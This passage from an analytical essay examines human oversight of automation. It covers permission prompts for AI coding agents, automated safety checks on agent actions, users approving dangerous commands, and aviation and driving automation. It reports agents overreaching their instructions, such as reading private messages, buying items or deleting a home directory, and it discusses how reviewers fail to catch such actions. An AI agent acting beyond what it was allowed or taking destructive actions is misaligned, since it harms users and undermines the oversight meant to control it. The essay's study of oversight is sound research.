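Refusing an agent's proposal usually leaves files and accounts as they were, so it rarely causes harm. In the one-decision formula, u is therefore close to 0, and the chance of an unsafe outcome is about e·f_w, the chance that a proposal is unsafe times the chance that the person approves an unsafe proposal. Approving more of the safe proposals saves time but adds almost no safety. The guarantee depends on people refusing unsafe proposals, so the main danger is that they approve proposals without reviewing them.

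Rare errors add up over many prompts. If 1 proposal in 500 is unsafe and an agent shows 200 prompts a day, someone who approves everything will permit an unsafe action every two or three days.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of proposals if 97% were safe.

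The later article also describes a more direct test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The published counts give this breakdown:

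| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. A second reviewer is most needed for the commands that the check missed, but the testers refused just 5% of those. Using both would therefore have caught only six more commands than the check alone.

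Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain this decline, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue within the session can't explain why testers failed to refuse about 83% of dangerous commands early on.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. In an earlier Anthropic test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The company warned then that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

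Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this difference must come from users rejecting plans that are safe but not what they wanted. Still, it suggests that people engage more when they can see what they are deciding.

### Habit, deadlines and the number of prompts

To find out how people handle these prompts at work, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions:

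- 47.7% said they read requests carefully
- 33.6% said they skim them
- 20.6% said they approve by default
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

The interviews suggest why. One practitioner stopped paying attention once the approval requests became familiar. Another complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third, describing a deadline three hours away, said "I'm not going to read anything" and planned to test the result instead.

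In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. These are self-reports from volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, so real scrutiny is probably lower.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system that learned from a tired user's clicks could infer that the user no longer wanted approval prompts.

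More prompts can reduce scrutiny because attention is limited. Someone with ten minutes a day for reviewing can spend 30 seconds on each of 20 prompts but only 3 seconds on each of 200. Most prompts also request approval for harmless actions, so people learn to approve them without reading, much as doctors learn to ignore alerts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the user has to both get a task done with the agent and supervise it, and that these two jobs conflict.

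Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the effect. A simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C prompts, then gets worse by two percentage points with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%. After ℓ prompts, the reviewer's reliability is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C)).

An automated guard scores 125 possible actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. A low threshold tires the reviewer before dangerous actions arrive, while a high one lets dangerous actions through without review. For C = 25, the best threshold sends 64% of actions for review, and 42% of dangerous actions get through. When every action is sent for review, 57% of dangerous actions get through.

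Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so it shows only that extra prompts could make a system less safe. The curve also starts with a perfect reviewer. The testers in Anthropic's experiment started at 17%, so their attention could fall much less.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can run almost any program on a computer.

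### A command does not show its effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision. Some reports involved both.

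The causes also overlap. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software that runs the agent contributed to 218. Public reports are a poor measure of how often review fails, because few people post about a bad command they refused.

An approval prompt often shows a shell command, but the user needs to know what will happen to their files. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs whatever is in `setup.py`, so approving it without opening the file means approving unknown instructions. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The shell expands that symbol to the user's home directory, so the command deleted the directory instead. A user who checked only that the command matched the agent's stated aim could easily have approved it.

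Someone who reads an approval prompt carefully can spot an obviously destructive command, but not an effect that depends on the contents of another file or on earlier steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative design.

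*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so the prompt alone gives no reason to refuse.

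Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposals, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
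| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People with the fullest prompts approved fewer proposals, both safe and unsafe, but they were also better at telling the two apart. The measure of discrimination used earlier for advice, d′, rises from about 1.26 in the first row to 1.77 in the last. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The extra benefit of stating the combined effect could be due to chance, because the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

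Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe proposals, although half of all proposals were unsafe and each person made only 12 decisions. The better prompts also took about twice as long to review. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours, so informative prompts are practical only if there are few of them.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work first and having the user review the effects afterwards. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps all the agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, so the real files stay as they were. The user can see which files the agent added, altered or deleted, and can discard everything. The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password.

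Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so only the user's final review could have stopped them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less. YoloFS covers only files, so it cannot hold back an email or a payment.

### Rules that users write in advance

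People could also make some decisions before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three arrangements with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the user's instructions.

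One group approved every action. For a second group, an AI reviewer allowed 8 actions automatically and passed the other 10 to the group, including all 7 that overreached. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | User-written rules |
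|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreaching actions carried out | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The rules gave the weakest protection because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent proposed. They individually approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. They also allowed 24 of 56 actions that they had said before the simulation the agent should never take.

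People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, which could make the rest of the group look more lenient. But the gap is still large in the last row of the table, which includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action. The difference between rules and automated review was not reliable after correction for multiple tests. Yan added extra participants to the rules group without random assignment, but the original randomised sample gave a similar result.

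The study doesn't explain why people who set rules approved more. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected, but they reported feeling no more in control than the other groups. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though the instructions hadn't mentioned a call.

The results do not fit well with a simple theory of fatigue, because the group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreaching actions. Automated review removed eight routine prompts, and seven in ten of the remaining prompts were for overreaching actions, but people did not become stricter. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out fatigue in a long working day. But it suggests that cutting the number of prompts is not enough to make people examine the rest.

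### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

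Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, rising auto-approval is not a loss of oversight, and requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

These figures have other explanations, several of which Anthropic lists. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from users adjusting a setting they never liked. The two averages could also come from different people, some who stop checking and others who still approve each step and interrupt often.

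Users most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but most interruptions look like ordinary steering. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt or redirect agents, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and the same person may well do both on different tasks.

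Several measurements could separate active supervision from inattention:

| Measurement | If experienced users are watching | If they have stopped paying attention |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions within auto-approved sessions | Common, especially around risky steps | Rare, or mostly about delays |
| Time from a mistake to the interruption | Short enough to limit the damage | Long, often after the task has ended |
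| Harmless test errors planted in the agent's work | Experienced users stop more of them than new users do | Experienced users stop fewer |
| The same users followed over time on similar tasks | Interruptions rise as individual approvals fall | Both fall |

Anthropic could probably measure the first row from its existing logs. Planting errors would be the strongest test, because it would also count the mistakes that nobody noticed. The experiment with 1,053 testers used planted errors to test approval prompts, but not to test people watching an agent work.

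People may struggle to keep watching an agent even when they intend to. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervisors who rarely need to act lose track of what the system is doing and, over time, lose the skills needed to take over. Much of their evidence comes from older automation and other uses of AI, so it is uncertain how fast this happens with agents.

Interrupting also works only if the person can react before the harm is done. A user can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong part of a program, but not one that has just sent an email. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about four times in 500 actions. A person could read four prompts carefully, but the software would need to identify which actions were irreversible.

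## Warnings, automatic action and the right to override

Some hazards leave a person only seconds to react. For a few of these, engineers first built a warning and later a system that acts unless the person stops it. Cars and aircraft are the best comparisons for advisory AI.

### Braking for the driver

Forward-collision warning alerts drivers when they are about to hit the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking usually gives the same warning, then brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, compared cars fitted with these systems as an option with the same models without them. The IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) covers crashes in 22 states, and the institute later updated the results with more data. Autoblog's *Automatic emergency braking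 prevents rear-end crashes* (2022) reports a larger study by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. The IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) covers 62 trucking companies.

| Reduction in rear-end crashes | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, all crashes (IIHS) | 27% | 50% |
| Cars, crashes with injuries (IIHS) | 20% | 56% |
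| Cars, crashes with injuries (PARTS) | 19% | 53% |
| Large trucks (IIHS) | 44% | 41% |

Of every 100 rear-end crashes that cars would have had without either system, 73 still happened with the warning alone and 50 with automatic braking. Braking therefore prevented about a third of the crashes that the warning did not. The benefit is larger for injuries, partly because braking lowers the speed of the remaining crashes.

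The IIHS adjusted for where owners kept their cars and for drivers' characteristics, but people who pay extra for safety equipment may still drive more carefully. Most of the cars also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front and may account for some of the benefit. Neither problem seems likely to explain the whole difference in benefit between warnings and automatic braking, since both also affect cars with warnings.

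The braking systems have also improved. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports a 46% reduction in crashes for cars from model years 2015–2017 and a 52% reduction for those from 2021–2023.

The truck result surprised the researchers. The IIHS suggests that differences in the drivers or in the companies' systems may explain it. The drivers were professionals, and the data came from a programme that records them on video, so they may have responded to nearly every warning they could. If they were already braking in time, automatic braking would have added little.

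### Pulling up for the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to this kind of crash. Since September 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with Auto GCAS, software that pulls the aircraft up without pilot input just before it would hit the ground. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

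A warning would not have been enough in a 2016 incident in which an F-16 pilot lost consciousness. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes video of the recovery, the system's fourth confirmed save. Fighter Sweep reports that an instructor told the student pilot to pull up and that the software then did so at 8,760 feet, with the aircraft travelling at 652 knots. The dive from 17,000 feet to the ground would have taken about 15 seconds, and pilots who black out often need longer than that to recover.

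The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents. These counts do not come from a controlled comparison, and some of the pilots might have recovered by themselves. The counts also leave out any harm from unnecessary pull-ups. But an unconscious pilot has no other protection. None of the F-16 pilots whom Fighter Sweep interviewed disliked the system, which suggests that it rarely interferes. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths, but this is a claim about the software's capability rather than a measured result.

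### Autopilots that fly resolution advisories

Pilots often fail to follow resolution advisories or follow them too weakly, so Airbus developed a function that lets the autopilot fly them. Airbus's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* explains that the function goes on standby when TCAS issues a traffic advisory. If a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot climbs or descends 200 feet per minute faster than the advisory requires, then returns towards the selected altitude once the danger has passed. The crew can take over at any time.

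On more than 130,000 flights by A350 and A380 aircraft, crews left the autopilot on during 91% of resolution advisories. This figure measures how often crews accepted automatic action, not how well they responded, since a crew that switched the autopilot off may have flown the advisory well by hand. In the older A320 and A330 families, the function that lets the autopilot fly an advisory was active on only slightly more than 30% of aircraft.

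SESAR, a European air-traffic research programme, simulated what would happen if every aircraft with TCAS had such a function. SESAR's 2011 *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* assumes that 20% of crews ignore advisories when they fly by hand. If the other crews respond in the standard way, TCAS leaves 32.3% of the near-collision risk that would exist without it. The table shows the risk that remains when the autopilot follows advisories, depending on how fast it responds and whether the crews who would have ignored the advisory let it act.

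| Autopilot's delay | These crews still refuse | Every aircraft follows the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 30.3% | 11.6% |
| 4 seconds | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 5 seconds | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 7 seconds | 38.6% | 22.9% |

With a 4-second delay, better flying by itself reduces the remaining risk by only 1.4 percentage points. Following the advisories that crews would have ignored reduces it by another 18.4 points. More than nine tenths of the benefit therefore depends on crews not using their right to switch the autopilot off. A slow autopilot can be worse than manual flying, partly because it also responds late when TCAS strengthens or reverses its advice.

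SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* requires that the crew not be able to disable the automatic response in advance, although they can get the same effect by switching TCAS to a mode that gives only traffic advisories. They can still disconnect the autopilot during an encounter.

How pilots use that freedom depends on the advisory. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested airline pilots in a simulator, with a controller directing them through busy traffic towards Dallas–Fort Worth. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. Automatic responses increased full compliance overall, but they greatly reduced the share of time in compliance for "crossing climbs", which take the aircraft up through the other aircraft's altitude.

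A crossing climb can look like a mistake because it initially brings the two aircraft closer in height. Pilots may therefore have stopped the autopilot when it began to climb, though the result alone doesn't prove this. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* argues that as automation takes over routine tasks, safety depends more on how well people decide when to disengage it. Automation that people can stop may fail when the right action looks wrong to them.

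### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known case of the opposite problem is the 737 MAX, where the automatic action was wrong and the crew could not stop it in time. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became too steep. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

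The crews could override MCAS in two ways. Switches on the control column countered it briefly, but it started again five seconds later if the reading was still too high. The Lion Air captain used these about 20 times. Two other switches cut the power to the motor that MCAS used. A different crew had used them on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also used them, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail surface by hand. They seem to have turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

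Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the nose-down movement. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced this movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. The failure also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crews had to deal with several apparent problems at once. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

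The redesigned software compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Comparing the sensors makes a wrong action less likely, and the other two changes make one easier to survive.

### When automatic action is safer

These cases suggest a more general condition. Suppose that a system detects a hazard and can either warn the person or act by itself. As before, H is the harm that responding to a real hazard prevents, and C is the harm from responding to a false alarm. Let

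- e be the share of the system's activations that are wrong,
- f_r and f_w be the chances that the person follows a right or wrong warning in time,
- s be the chance that the person spots a wrong automatic action and stops it in time,
- k be the chance that the person stops a right one.

With a warning, harm occurs when the person fails to follow a right warning or follows a wrong one. The average harm per activation is

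(1−e)(1−f_r)H + e·f_w·C.

With automatic action, harm occurs when the person stops a right action or fails to stop a wrong one:

(1−e)kH + e(1−s)C.

Automatic action is therefore safer if

(1−e)(1−f_r−k)H > e(1−s−f_w)C.

The left side is the harm avoided by acting when the person would have missed or ignored the warning, and the right side is the added harm from wrong actions that nobody stops. The table uses invented values to show how large e can be before automatic action becomes the worse choice.

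| Situation | f_r | f_w | s | k | H/C | Action is safer if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time to respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| A few seconds | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| A few seconds, but wrong action does little harm | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 81% |
| A minute or more | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1 | 13% |

Extra time weakens the case for automatic action by making people better at responding to warnings, but it also strengthens the case by helping them stop mistaken automatic actions. The first effect is larger in this table. If people follow nearly every correct warning, as the truck drivers may have done, even very accurate automation adds little.

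The relevant error rate is the share of activations that are wrong, not the chance of an error per hour. In the earlier example of a rare hazard, that share was 91%. If people had a few seconds to respond to a warning, automatic action would be safer only if a false activation did less than about a twenty-fourth of the harm of the hazard. Unnecessary braking might do that little harm on an empty road, but perhaps not in front of a lorry. MCAS probably had a similar problem. Sensor faults were rare, but so were the steep angles it was meant to correct, so a large share of its activations were likely to be false.

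Fast automation can lower e because it allows advisories to come later, when the danger is clearer. SESAR also simulated a version of TCAS that issued advisories 3 seconds later and had the autopilot respond after 2 seconds instead of the usual 5. Risk was about 60% lower than with manual flying, and some unnecessary advisories to aircraft levelling off disappeared. But in one simulated encounter, waiting reduced the vertical separation from 1,200 feet to 50.

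The condition does not cover hazards that the system misses. The IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) found that crash-prevention systems reduced rear-end crashes with other cars by 53%, but with motorcycles by only 41% and with trucks by 38%. Drivers who come to rely on automatic braking could be worse off when the system fails to detect a hazard.

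### What European law assumes

Boeing counted on pilots to recognise and correct a fault. Laws on AI often depend on a similar assumption about the people who use it. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, asylum and criminal justice. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

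- understand what the system can and cannot do
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as those in courts and schools, were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for these systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

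Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for making the provider responsible for enabling people to be aware of automation bias, because the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, where workload and management also affect it. That organisation must assign oversight to competent people but has no matching duty about automation bias. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because a regulator often needs to know the right decision to show that someone relied on the system too much.

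A requirement to enable awareness is also weaker than a requirement to prevent over-reliance. The physicians in Pakistan did worse when given wrong advice, despite their AI training. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and users accountable. This would help, though researchers haven't yet found a reliable remedy.

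Article 14 also covers the error of accepting incorrect outputs but does not specifically address rejecting correct ones, an error that the power to override makes possible. If a system's safety depends on people carrying out good advice, a provider could comply with the article and still leave most of the risk in place.

### What American medical rules assume

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the human reviewer differently. Under American law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device and so avoids the FDA's device rules. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, lists four conditions. The software must:

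1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace
2. display or analyse medical information
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional
4. enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software needs, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's record. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. For example, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems may be exempt from device regulation, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours is not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)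 notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is "time-critical".

The FDA is right that time matters. Its guidance says automation bias increases in urgent situations, which would mean a lower s and a higher f_w in the condition above. But its test is whether a clinician *could* review the advice, not whether clinicians do review it or catch mistakes when they try. The guidance says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it does not set a minimum rate for catching errors. In the CORA trial, physicians were worse at resisting wrong answers when the cited sources seemed to support those answers.

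The FDA lists drug-interaction alerts among its examples of software that can meet the conditions. Doctors override most of these alerts, so the more likely danger is under-reliance, which the test does not address.

The AI Act requires human oversight alongside other protections, such as rules on accuracy and data. In the American test, the possibility of human review is part of the reason for not regulating the software as a device. If people turn out to be poor reviewers, the AI Act's other protections still apply, but the American decision not to regulate becomes harder to justify.

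### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that such rules can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machines, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and others demand that human involvement be "meaningful". His argument has two steps:

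1. People cannot reliably do what these policies ask. They often follow bad advice, override good advice, and apply their discretion unevenly between groups.
2. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. Agencies can adopt faulty or controversial tools by pointing to the human in charge, and when something goes wrong, the official at the front line takes the blame instead of the agency or the developer.

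Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan and approve or reject it.

The first step is too strong as a general claim, since the child-protection workers in Allegheny County did limit the damage from a faulty score. But their example doesn't justify a law that assumes good oversight everywhere, because they had information that the tool lacked, and a rule that gives someone the power to override can't guarantee that person will have such information.

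The second step is mostly a claim about politics and is harder to test. To confirm it, researchers would need to know whether agencies would have rejected or improved their tools if they could not have promised human oversight. Some might instead have used the same tools with no human involved.

Defenders of oversight can also reply that it serves purposes besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several, including accountability and respect for the dignity of the person affected.

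**Accountability.** Unlike an algorithm, a named official can explain a decision, answer questions in court and lose their job over it. But holding the official responsible is fair only if they had a real chance to decide otherwise. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone". A reviewer with 30 seconds per case and a quota to meet is in that position. This reply therefore supports making the agency answerable for whether reviewers have enough time, information and authority, which is close to what Green wants.

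**The value of a human decision.** Someone facing prison or the loss of a child may reasonably want another person to hear them out, even if a machine would make slightly fewer mistakes. A human can also show mercy or recognise circumstances that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. This is probably the best reply to Green, because it does not depend on people being more accurate. However, human decisions can also do harm, such as the extra misconduct in the bail study. The reply also requires the official to consider the case, since approving a score without reading the file does not give the defendant a hearing or a more accurate decision.

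This second reply is weak for car brakes or fighter jets, where nobody has an interest in having a human decide for its own sake. It is strongest in courts and welfare offices, where there is usually time for an official to read the file and listen to the person concerned.
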